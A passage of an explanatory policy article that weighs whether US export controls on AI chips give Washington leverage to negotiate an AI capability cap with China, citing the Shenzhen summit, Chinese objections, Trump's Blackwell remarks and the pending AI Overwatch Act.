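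People who think controls create leverage can point to the Shenzhen summit, where Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero saw this as part of an effort to stop further controls, telling Bloomberg that "China needs to stop this spiral", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If Beijing wants relief that badly, Washington could offer it in return for concessions.

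Critics reply that the controls give Beijing reason never to depend on an American promise. Huang says that banning all chip sales pushes China to build its own industry. He has an obvious financial interest, but China's restrictions on the H200 suggest that Beijing has decided not to depend on the US. It imposed them, however, when the US was offering chips. Guo Jiakun called the November rule "a typical act of economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. A government that sees the controls this way would be slow to sign a cap that left its chip supply dependent on American goodwill.

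Both views are partly right. The 2025 truce shows that the two governments can trade away export restrictions, and that China has its own to trade. But they gave up those measures to calm a trade war, and neither accepted a limit on AI in return. The US controls also work as leverage only if the US is willing to remove them when China complies. McGuire wants to use them to extend the American lead, and if China expected them to stay whatever it did, it would have no reason to accept a cap.

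Trump has not used the controls to bargain over safety. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reported that he told Fox News in Shenzhen he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China "in two years or three years", once the company had something better. He asked for nothing in exchange. The offer may not be worth much, because companies have used each generation of chips for frontier training for about four years, and Blackwell chips began shipping in late 2024. On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026) reported that he said China should not have access to the technology.

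Congress may soon limit what Trump can offer China in return for a cap on chips. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, have brought the AI Overwatch Act into the final negotiations over the annual defence bill, which usually passes in December. The act's supporters want to stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. If it passes on those terms, Trump could not offer Blackwells until at least mid-2028, about seven months before he leaves office.
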